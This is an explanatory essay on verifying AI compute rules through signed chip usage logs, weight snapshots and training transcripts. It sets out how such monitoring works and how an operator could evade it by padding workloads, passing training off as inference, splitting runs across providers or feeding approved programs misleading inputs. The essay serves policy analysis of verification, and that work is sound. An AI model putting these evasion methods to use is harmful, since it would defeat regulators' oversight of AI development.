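# The gap between what AI chips log and what they compute

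## What a chip's usage record contains and what its signature proves

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. Most AI chips in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A developer connects thousands of them to train a model, which means finding the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model behaves. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model for its users.

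Building the largest models requires a great many AI chips, so researchers have proposed using the chips to check whether developers follow rules on AI. Each chip would log its activity in a usage record and sign the record cryptographically. A verifier, such as a regulator or a rival government under a treaty, would read the records and decide whether the operator (the party running the chips) had complied.

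The signature on a chip's usage record proves only which chip the record came from and that nobody has altered it since. The verifier no longer has to take the operator's word for what happened, but the record does not include the computation's purpose. The verifier has to infer that, and the operator chooses what the chips compute. Even if engineers ruled out stolen keys and forged entries, the verifier could still draw a false conclusion from an accurate record.

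### From physical event to conclusion

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how signed reports of this kind could work. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. With a few details added to its account, the path from the chip to the verifier's verdict has six steps.

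1. Something physical happens. A multiplication circuit switches, data move between memory and processor, the chip draws current.
2. A counter or a sensor registers the event. A counter goes up by one for each event of a defined kind, and a sensor turns a quantity such as power into a number at regular intervals. If the part works and nobody has interfered with it, the number matches the event.
3. Firmware, the low-level software built into the device, reads the number and adds the time and the chip's identity. The verifier can rely on this step only if the firmware is the version it expects. Attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running, can settle that.
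4. The firmware writes a log entry. It may also store a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, a missing or reordered entry becomes noticeable.
5. The chip signs the entry with a private key that should never leave the device. The verifier received the matching public key beforehand and uses it to check that this chip produced this entry and that the content is intact.
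6. The verifier draws a conclusion, for example that these chips spent March serving customers, or that nobody used them to train a model above a legal limit.

The signature protects the content of the entry, and if the counters are sound and the firmware is known, the verifier can trust the numbers too. That takes the verifier as far as the fifth link. Suppose an entry records that a chip performed 1.4 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations between noon and one o'clock. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks need, and this figure is about what a good data-center chip performs in an hour under heavy load. Even if the entry is true, the signature doesn't cover the separate claim that the chip was training a language model.

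The signature also doesn't reveal chips that sent in nothing. An operator could file honest records for half of its machines and none for the rest. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to know which chips make up a cluster. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for monitoring AI training, adds surveillance of the chip supply chain because a buyer who has secretly amassed chips could understate the total.

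### What present chips record

Most of this chain does not exist yet. GPUs contain performance counters, which tally memory accesses, floating-point operations and data movement between chips. Programmers use them to find faults and slow code. The counters were never meant as evidence, and the user can control and reset them, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) go further and say that commercial GPUs have no trustworthy usage monitoring at all. Even the H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, offers no sealed log, and anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Attestation is available, but it covers where a workload (a job running on one or more chips) came from and whether the system isolates it from others, not how the job uses the chip's resources.

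Cloud companies hold a good deal of usage data. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several. Providers record the type of hardware a customer rented and the hours of use, because they bill for them. To maintain the service, they also keep telemetry, which is routine measurements of a machine's state such as power draw and network traffic. Some collect the utilization of individual chips. Providers typically cannot inspect or retain customers' code and data, by design. Heim and colleagues judge that the billing data are the hardest for a customer to falsify. Customers could alter their workloads to make the technical measurements misleading, though they would probably lose performance. All of these are the provider's records, and the chips do not sign them. Some leading AI firms run their own data centers,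 so there the provider and the operator are the same company.

O'Gara and colleagues propose turning the existing counters into "secure meters" that the user could not reset. Monotonic counters, whose values can only increase and are kept when the power goes off, would store the totals. A chip performs arithmetic far faster than permanent memory can store a running count, so they suggest saving the value at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a small reserve of charge to save it once more if the power fails. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the operator cannot tamper with through ordinary software, could read the meters and prepare the report.

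They see three uses for the signed reports, some much harder than others. Compute accounting is measuring how much computation took place, and a meter and a key could be enough for it. Workload classification is an attempt to tell AI from other work, or training from everyday use, by the pattern of activity. Detailed workload verification would confirm facts about the model or its data, such as whether the training set contained material on weapons. Heim and colleagues judge that this last use is not possible at present without direct access to the customer's code and data. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to make classification hold up against an operator who deliberately manipulates the measurements. They also leave open how to combine reports from many chips, since a single chip's report may be of little use to an auditor when a large job runs on thousands.

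### Totals, traces and hashes

The entries in a usage record can be of three kinds, and a verifier can do different things with each.

Totals are single numbers for a period: operations performed, bytes moved, energy consumed, hours in use. They are easy to keep and reveal few trade secrets. James Petrie, a co-author of the 2025 paper, has argued for metering clock cycles, which are relatively easy to track, harder to tamper with and a fair proxy for the number of operations in training. Most totals have several possible explanations. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list of things a chip could meter and the work each would indicate. Heavy use of the floating-point units indicates high-accuracy matrix multiplication, which nearly all neural networks do whatever the task. Traffic on the fast links between chips indicates either of two kinds of work, listed as "distributed training, distributed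 inference".

Traces, which are series of measurements over time such as power draw every second or memory traffic every millisecond, contain much more information. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to show tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little contact with the internet. A service for the public, by contrast, has busy and quiet hours. Memory traffic can differ too, because a model that writes text one word at a time has to reread its weights for each new word unless the operator handles many users' requests together. Researchers have used regularities like these to build workload classifiers, programs that guess a workload's type from measurements. But these regularities result from efficient engineering, and an operator willing to waste some capacity can disrupt them.

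A hash in the log identifies an object, typically the program that ran or the weights in memory at a given moment. Shavit's design depends on snapshots of weights. Unlike traces, which provide statistical evidence, hashes identify objects exactly. If the verifier holds a copy of an approved program and the hashes match, the chip loaded that program. If the verifier has nothing to compare the hash with, it learns almost nothing, because a hash doesn't reveal what was hashed. Two different hashes of the weights, taken an hour apart, show that the weights in memory changed. The chip may have been training the model, or the operator may have loaded another one.

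Chips don't log everything, partly because the weights, code and data they process are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. O'Gara and colleagues note that the more of the chip a monitor can read, the greater the risk of a leak and the more openings an attacker gets. Operators are therefore most likely to accept coarse records, from which a verifier can infer the least.

### Why the total is the same for training and for use

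Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model on a batch of text takes three steps. In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the network, multiplying by the weights in each layer, to predict each next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers from the prediction error, computing how a small change in each weight would change the error. In the optimizer update, they adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. A long training run repeats these steps many thousands of times. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged.

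The cost of each follows from a rough count. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass does two calculations of that size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the adjustment for the weight itself, which makes 4 more. The optimizer update happens once per batch, and a batch may hold millions of tokens, so its share is negligible. Training therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference about 2. (The count leaves out some smaller terms, including work that grows with the length of the text.)

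Take a model with 10 billion parameters and train it on 100 billion tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Now run the same model, without training it any further, on 300 billion tokens:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The two jobs require the same total computation. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, either would occupy a single chip for about 4,200 hours, or a thousand chips for a little over four hours. Inference often runs less efficiently, so the chip-hours might differ, but they would also differ between a well-written and a badly written training program. Three tokens of inference take as much computation as one token of training, whatever the model's size.

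The general form makes the difficulty plainer. Let C be the total in the log, N the number of parameters, D the tokens used in training, S the tokens served to users, and W all other work, such as simulating weather:

C = 6ND + 2NS + W

The signature vouches for C. The verifier wants 6ND, and any value from zero up to C is consistent with the log.

Heim and colleagues observe that a customer's total use puts an upper bound on the computation in any one workload, even if nobody has classified it. If all the chips an operator has ever had access to performed fewer operations in total than a legal limit, no training run on them exceeded that limit. This holds whatever the operator says about its workloads, as long as the list of chips is complete. Unfortunately, the bound helps least with the companies that matter most, because large AI companies serve so many users that their totals are far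 above any limit and can't rule out a training run above the limit.

### The rules that such records would serve

Two laws in force impose duties on AI developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents, and it places further duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The US federal Executive Order 14110 also used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

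The European duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its future is less certain because Congress may pass a law overriding state AI rules.

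Neither the AI Act nor the executive order requires anyone to produce signed records from chips. Developers calculate the figures themselves. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that both laws lacked robust means of verifying compliance, and the usage record is one proposed way to provide them.

A chip's total computation would not show how much of it legally counts as training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly a month on ten thousand chips. Serving 50 trillion tokens with the same model gives the same total but, unlike the training, triggers no duty. Separating forward passes from backward ones would not fully solve the problem, because the AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic data, text that one model writes so that a developer can train on it, towards the computation used for training. The same forward pass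 may or may not count, depending on whether its output goes to a paying customer or into a training set. A meter on the chip would register no difference, because the computation is identical in both cases.

Other proposed rules depend even more on what the computation is for. Shavit considers rules about the content of the training data, the share of training that uses reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and reward), and the finished model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose what share of their computation goes to each purpose, and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. In its example, the recommended change cuts a company's research on making models more capable from 64% of its computation to 19%, and raises the share for serving customers from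 19% to 51%. The company's chips could log the same number of operations before and after the change.

The matter has become pressing because Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation to limit the speed of frontier development, and somebody would have to check compliance. In the same essay, he calls federal override of state laws "hotly debated", a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Both want states to remain free to go further than the federal government.

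### How a genuine log can mislead

How much a verifier can infer depends on the operator, usually called the prover in papers on verification protocols. An honest operator could say what its chips were doing, and the records would serve to catch mistakes. An operator that does not mind exposure can expel the inspectors. The interesting case is an operator between these two. Shavit calls it a "covert adversary", a term borrowed from cryptography for a party that may gain by breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. O'Gara and colleagues use a similar scale, on which operators in "covertly adversarial" settings will spend substantial resources on cheating but want to avoid being caught.

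Under this assumption, the verifier can deter the operator without making cheating impossible, as long as detection is likely enough or disguise is burdensome enough. How much is enough depends on the stakes. A company that faces fines at home may give up if disguise uses up a good part of its computing power, whereas a government that expects a military advantage may accept that loss without much hesitation. Tampering with a meter is risky for the operator because a broken seal or failed signature is the kind of evidence it wants to avoid. It is safer to leave the meter alone and give it something harmless-looking to measure, which can be done in three broad ways.

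The first is disguised work, in which the operator changes how a job runs so that its measurements resemble those of another job. O'Gara and colleagues mention irrelevant computation that an operator adds as noise to confuse a classifier. This padding uses operations that could have gone to training. It also raises the recorded total while it blurs the trace, so a verifier with both traces and totals is better off than one with either alone. If the rule is based only on totals, the operator needs no disguise, because it can call the training inference and the total will still fit.

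Splitting a workload can hide its size because each record covers only one chip, site or provider. A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the European threshold. If it is spread evenly over three providers, each records 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and every record is correct. The legal duty still applies, because the law counts the computation behind the model wherever it took place, but no single provider can tell that the duty exists. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where criminals break a large payment into small ones to stay below the amount that banks must report. The term "compute structuring" now covers both splitting a workload and altering it to escape such a rule. A better meter does not help against splitting, because the verifier needs to combine records from different places and know that they belong to the same job.

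Misleading inputs are mainly a problem for hashes. A hash can prove that an approved program ran, but what many programs do depends on their settings and data, and the program's hash is the same whatever those are. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the small security processors that handle a chip's keys can work faultlessly and still produce untrustworthy output if something has corrupted their inputs. Their concern is tampering, but the same problem arises when nobody has tampered with anything and the verifier has assumed the wrong inputs. The verifier could also ask for hashes of the settings and data, as some designs do, but it would then have to know what those data are. Shavit remarks that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

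## Theoretical limits on reading purpose from a record of operations

Computer scientists encountered the gap between a program's identity and its behaviour long before anyone proposed monitoring AI chips. In the early 2000s, the computer industry designed security chips that would let a personal computer prove to a remote party which software it had started. The chip checked a hash of the first piece of software to run, that piece checked the next, and so on up to the operating system, which signed a hash of the application. The remote party could then refuse to deal with a machine running software it had not approved.

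In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that the remote party wants to know how the software behaves, but the signature only identifies which software it is. An approved program can have bugs or be malicious. Its hash also doesn't show its state while it runs or the input it is processing. Even keeping a list of approved hashes is hard, because users install patches in different combinations, and twenty independent patches allow more than a million versions of one program.

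### Approved programs with unknown inputs

The objection is strongest for interpreters, which are programs that run other programs given to them as input. An interpreter has the same hash whether it runs a calculator or a virus. Much AI work relies on machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch, which present a similar problem. A developer's script can call the framework's operations in any order, and the same framework can train a model or serve it. To learn which, the verifier would also need the script, settings, weights and data, each of which requires the operator to reveal more.

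Haldar and colleagues proposed using the interpreter that runs a program to check what the program does. They modified a Java virtual machine, which runs programs written in a portable code, to observe and report on those programs. In one trial, it checked that a file-sharing program gave its own network address in its messages and that any file it offered existed. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the checks. In the other trial, a server that distributes pieces of a search for large prime numbers tested volunteers' computers for speed and arithmetic precision before relying on their answers.

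Both trials worked because the rules were written in terms of things the virtual machine could observe. For an AI chip, "this program never changes the weights" might be such a rule, but "this program serves customers" is not. The verifier still needs a signed hash to identify the virtual machine, so it has to trust that one program based on its identity to learn how the others behave. Haldar and colleagues also found few existing code analysis methods that could answer queries from a remote server, since most aimed to protect a computer from foreign code.

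In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, suggested that a machine should attest to properties, such as strict separation between its processes, rather than disclose its exact configuration. Their motive was partly commercial, since film distributors that approved only a few mainstream configurations would shut out Linux. Ideally, the hardware would determine a configuration's properties itself, but Sadeghi and Stüble judged this "difficult, if not impossible". They relied instead on a trusted third party, which evaluates configurations in advance and signs certificates linking each one to a property. The machine can then prove that it has a certified configuration without revealing which one.

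AI companies might like this arrangement because they would show their code to an evaluator rather than to a rival government. However, the evaluator could not honestly certify that a general framework never trains anything. It could certify a cut-down program that can only serve models, but the operator would have to accept running nothing else on those chips. The scheme also assumes that nothing alters the software's state after the machine starts, which Sadeghi and Stüble admit is hard to achieve with ordinary operating systems.

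Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, moved from the software that a machine loads to the instructions that it executes. A program consists of blocks of instructions joined by branches, and their method, control-flow attestation, takes a fingerprint of the route through them. After each block, the device hashes the block's label N together with the previous result:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

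The device signs the last value. The verifier has the same program and has already computed the values that legitimate routes through it produce. Loops would greatly increase the number of legitimate values, so the device hashes each loop separately and reports how many times it ran.

Abera and colleagues tried this on a syringe pump's control program, which has 13,000 instructions. In one attack, they corrupted the variable that holds the dose. The program took only legitimate branches, but the loop that moves the syringe ran the wrong number of times, which the verifier could detect from the loop count. Attestation added 1.2 seconds to the delivery of half a millilitre, which takes an hour at a typical medical rate.

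A record of the route a program takes reveals more than a hash of the program, and for AI it could show that known software had entered its backward pass. It would show little about the content of the work. A standard language model performs the same sequence of multiplications on a medical text as on a weapons text of the same length, so the route is the same. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that change the data but not the route, and they describe listing all routes through a general program as an open problem. They also designed their method to catch an outsider who hijacks a program whose proper behaviour everyone agrees on. An AI operator writes its own programs, so there may be no deviation from agreed behaviour to detect.

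Later systems sign the data too. According to *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024), data-flow attestation can bind a result to the proper execution of a function "on expected inputs". The expected input for a syringe pump is a dose, but for a training run it may be trillions of tokens that the operator chose, and the verifier doesn't know what to expect unless the operator tells it.

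### What Rice's theorem rules out

A well-known result in the theory of computation seems to rule out reading purpose from a record of operations. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Behaviour means which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

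Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program outputs a trained model. Take any program P and write a new program Q that runs P, discards the result, and then trains a model and outputs it. Q outputs a trained model if P eventually stops, and outputs nothing if P runs forever. Applying the checker to Q would show whether P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

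The theorem explains why Sadeghi and Stüble's ideal hardware, which would derive any property from any configuration, can't be built. But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that always gives a correct answer for every possible program. If a verifier allows its checker to return "don't know", the checker can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and the verifier can refuse to approve the programs it can't judge. The verifier can also restrict operators to a simple class of programs for which the question is easy.

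The problem narrows further if the operator declares a particular workload. The verifier then has one program, one set of inputs and a finished run, which it can in principle repeat and observe. Rice's theorem concerns the screening of arbitrary code in advance. It doesn't rule out analyzing any single program, and it has very little to do with the log of a completed job.

Lost information limits what an analyst can infer from a log. A log summarizes a workload, and different workloads can produce the same summary. For example, training and inference can have the same operation total. If two workloads produce identical records, no analysis of those records can distinguish them, regardless of the computing power available.

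Training and inference will usually leave somewhat different records, so the verifier has to reason with probabilities. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that a job was training, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then reads a trace that a training job is four times as likely to produce as an inference job. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which raises the probability to about 31%. If the operator has reshaped the job so that the trace is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10%, even if the trace is authentic. Unlike the limit from Rice's theorem, this one depends on what the chip records. More detailed records could restore the difference if training must leave some mark that inference does not.

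### Training without a backward pass

Training does not require a backward pass, although the backward pass is the obvious candidate for a sign of training in a record of operations. Developers train nearly all large models with it, and it needs a lot of memory because the chip must keep intermediate results from the forward pass to work back through them. But it only finds a direction in which to change the weights so that the error falls, and other methods can also find one.

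Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, revived an old method that estimates the direction by trial. Call the weights θ and the error on a batch of examples L(θ). The method draws a random direction z, with one number for each weight, and measures the error twice, once after a small step ε along z and once after the same step the other way. The difference gives the slope in that direction:

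g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

It then moves the weights downhill along z, by an amount proportional to g, and repeats the procedure with a new random direction. Each step needs two forward passes and no backward pass. MeZO, the version by Malladi and colleagues, also needs no more memory than inference.

MeZO was tested on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular task. With a model of 13 billion parameters and 1,000 examples per task, it came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or did better on 7 of 11 tasks, using a twelfth of the memory. It fell well short on some of the others; in one test of inference between sentences, ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9 and the best variant of MeZO scored 69.6.

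MeZO took 20,000 steps, against 625 for ordinary fine-tuning. Each MeZO step has two forward passes and takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for an ordinary training step, so with equal batch sizes MeZO would need about 21 times as many operations in total. Yet Malladi and colleagues report that it used half as many chip-hours on a model with 30 billion parameters. This is probably because MeZO needs less memory. One 80-gigabyte chip could train the 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO, but only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary method. Which method appears to use more resources could therefore depend on whether a log records operations or chip-hours.

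Later papers confirm that MeZO produces worse models than gradient-based training. *Addax* (2024), which combines the two approaches, also reports that MeZO converges more slowly. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports average scores of 73.0 for gradient-based training and 64.8 for MeZO on six language tasks with few examples.

These methods do not provide a way to train a large model from scratch. Classical theory predicts that they slow down in proportion to the number of weights, which would make them impractically slow for models with billions of weights. Malladi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning escapes this because a pretrained model already lies in a region where only a few directions matter much. Their method, MeZO, worked only when they phrased each task as a prompt resembling the model's original training. So a log without backward passes is good evidence against a conventional large training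 run but poor evidence against fine-tuning. MeZO also changes the weights at every step, which ordinary inference never does, so a verifier who could observe the weights would detect it even though the log shows no backward passes.

Evolution strategies extend the trial-and-error idea by making many slightly altered copies of a model, scoring each copy's answers, and shifting the weights towards the alterations that scored well. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used this method to fine-tune language models with several billion parameters and outperformed standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. Most of the computation in this kind of training consists of models answering questions.

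A model can, in a sense, learn while its weights stay fixed. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with suitably chosen weights, one simplified layer of a transformer (the usual design of a language model) does in its forward pass exactly what a step of gradient descent would do for a simple regression problem. The examples are in the model's input, and the improvement shows in its next prediction. When they trained small models on such problems, the models behaved almost identically to the one with hand-chosen weights. This is far from evidence that a large language model could acquire major new abilities this way, and the learning disappears with the input. But a rule against "training" still needs to define the term, because if it means changing stored weights, an operator can truthfully call this kind of learning inference.

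### When inference is part of training

Forward-only methods still play a minor role in training. Reinforcement learning, however, is now central to how companies build leading models, and most of its running time is inference. The model writes many attempts at a problem, known as rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The chips only generate text until the last step, when the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely, using ordinary forward and backward passes.

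The measured share of training time spent generating answers varies with the model and the length of its answers. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports 50% or more for a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, where answers are long, over 90% of the time in each training step.

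*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes training a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on nine machines, seven to generate text and two to update the weights. The updating machines spent about three quarters of their time waiting for data, so the developers estimate that generation took about 14 times as much computing as updating (7 divided by a quarter of 2). They divided the work this way to use their hardware sensibly, not to mislead an inspector, but accurate records from seven of the nine machines would still show inference.

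The share is smaller in operations than in hours. Using the rough costs of 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it, suppose the developer generates k tokens for every token it trains on. Generation then accounts for this share of the operations:

2k / (2k + 6)

Generation accounts for 25% of a reinforcement learning run's operations if the developer trains on everything it generates, and 57% if it trains on one token in four. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses similar accounting but adds a term for the scoring model. Generation takes much longer than these figures suggest because the chips constantly reread the model's weights from memory, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed as the main constraint. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation behind AI models, assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement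 learning and 15–35% in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The same run would therefore count quite differently against a limit in chip-hours than against a limit in operations.

This mattered less when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and more than 170% as many for Beam, an October 2026 model from Reflection AI. Lambert also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining falls from 67% of computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other later training rise from 5% to 55%. The latest quarters are projections. If they are roughly right, and if generation takes 80% of that later training,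 about 44% of the two companies' computing in late 2026 is inference done to train a model.

A detailed record might still help the verifier distinguish training from a public service. Training changes the model with every update, so the machines generating text for it need new weights repeatedly, whereas a public service can run for weeks on the same ones. But developers can also generate text with a fixed model, keep the best answers and train on them later, in which case the generating machines need no new weights and the record lacks this clue. Lambert lists a stage of this kind in the recipe for DeepSeek R1.

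People sometimes decide the purpose of a computation only after the chip has logged it. A company might answer a customer's question in March and decide in June to train on the conversation. Even a complete and correct March log would not contain that decision. Better counters can't help, because the missing fact is what someone did with the output afterwards. If the company does train on the conversation, the training will run on a chip that also has a log.

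### Cost bounds and declarations

A verifier that can't determine what a workload was can still use the total number of logged operations as an upper limit on how much forbidden work was done. It could lower this limit if it knew how many extra operations were needed to disguise that work. Suppose an operator's chips logged 10²⁴ FLOP, and every way of making training look like inference multiplied the operations required by 20. The operator could then have hidden at most 5 × 10²² FLOP of ordinary training.

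The calculation assumes that every method of disguise multiplies the computation by at least 20. An experiment with one inefficient method shows only that disguise is possible at that overhead, and someone may later find a more efficient method. To rely on the factor of 20, the verifier needs a proof that no method can do better, and such proofs usually concern the worst case, which real models may not match. MeZO, for example, fine-tuned large models far faster than the classical bounds implied. Without a bound that covers the models people actually use, the only safe ceiling is the full 10²⁴. Experiments would have to show whether physical quantities such as energy use can provide a firmer one.

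If the operator declares which program it ran, with which weights, inputs and outputs, the verifier no longer has to infer a purpose from a pattern of activity. It can recompute a sample and check whether the program produces the declared outputs from the declared inputs. Control-flow attestation already relies on the same principle. A mismatch is much stronger evidence than a suspicious trace, because an operator can explain an odd power curve more easily than an output that its declared model would not have produced.

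For reinforcement learning, the operator would have to declare what text the generating machines wrote and where it went, and the verifier would compare this with the data that the updating machines used. The same comparison could connect the customer's conversation in March to the training run in June, if the operator had kept hashes of both. It would work only for text that reached the training set without any change, even to punctuation.

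## Weight snapshots and training transcripts as evidence of what was trained

A declaration helps the verifier only if something ties it to the chips. Otherwise an operator could train one model, declare another, and hand over a perfectly reproducible account of the declared one. Shavit's design uses the model's weights to link the declaration to the chips. While a chip trains a model, its memory holds some of the current weights, and their values depend on nearly everything that has happened in the run so far.

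### From a memory snapshot to a training run

A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards of millions or billions of numbers and put one shard on each chip. Shavit's procedure starts from these shards.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly interrupts the work and copies the part of memory that holds the weights. If the operator knew the times in advance, it could put harmless weights in memory just before each copy.
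2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The copy itself goes to the operator's own storage.
3. For every training run, the operator keeps a training transcript. This contains the settings (including the seed for any random choices), the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full sets of weights saved at intervals.
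4. The operator regularly reports the hashes of its snapshots. With each one it reports hashes of the transcript that, it says, led to those weights.
5. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips. It checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
6. The operator loads the snapshot and the transcript into a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of chips that both sides trust. The cluster checks both against the reported hashes, starts from a checkpoint before the snapshot, repeats the training steps in between, and compares the result with the snapshot.
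7. If they agree, the verifier runs programs inside the cluster to see whether the transcript complies with the rule, for example on total computation or the content of the data.

The hash has to match exactly, and a match proves that the operator has handed over the same numbers that were in the chip's memory. Repeating the training can produce only an approximate match, because hardware noise makes two runs of the same steps diverge. The operator therefore has to keep the whole snapshot as well as its hash.

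A shard is useless to the verifier on its own, but few training runs could plausibly have produced it. Even if each weight were a single bit, a shard of a million weights could take 2^1,000,000 values, and a run with given data, settings and seed leads to almost exactly one of them. Shavit thinks it plausible, but does not prove, that an operator would find it very hard to construct a second legitimate transcript ending in the same weights. If so, transcripts would also show whether a hash changed because the chip was training or because the operator loaded another model. Training would be documented by a transcript leading from one snapshot to the next, while an operator who loaded another model would have to produce that model's transcript too.

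### How many chips to inspect

The verifier inspects chips because an operator might try to conceal the logs of those it used for a forbidden run. One chip with a snapshot from that run is enough to expose it. Shavit gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

- s is the number of chips the verifier inspects per period.
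- p is the probability of detection that it wants.
- H is the size of the training run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

H / aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, and dividing it by C gives their share of the operator's stock. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the probability that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying the two gives q, the probability that inspecting a randomly chosen chip exposes the run. The probability that all s inspections miss the run is (1 − q)ˢ, so the verifier picks s to keep this at or below 1 − p. The last factor spreads the inspections over several periods if the run lasts longer than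 one period.

In this example, an operator with 100,000 chips carries out a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection.

H / aT = 9.9 × 10²⁴ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 30) ≈ 3,819 chips

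q = 0.0382 × (1 − e⁻³) ≈ 0.0363

s ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62

About 62 inspections a month come to 758 a year. Shavit's table gives 771, the result of replacing ln(1 − q) with −q, which is a close approximation when q is small.

The number of inspections needed grows with the stock of chips and shrinks as the run gets larger. Among the same 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year would be enough to find a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a worldwide search, Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would then take 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each does 1,000 a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

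The example assumes that chips run at top speed, which they rarely do. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and 24 inspections a month would be enough. But a snapshot taken before the run reaches H can't prove that the run passed H, since the operator could have stopped at that point, so the 90% applies only to runs that continue to twice H. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would have to use half that number in the calculation, which gives about 124 inspections a month at full speed. Shavit proves that the operator can't improve its chances of avoiding detection by using more chips for a shorter time.

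### Unknown memory and exempt work

The firmware has to copy the right part of memory, but different training programs keep the weights in different places. Shavit suggests that the chip could also log the compiled program, so that the verifier could work out from the source code where the weights were. Alternatively, chips could run only programs that had been checked and signed by a server the verifier trusts. This would be more reliable, but few companies would want to have their code approved before they can run it.

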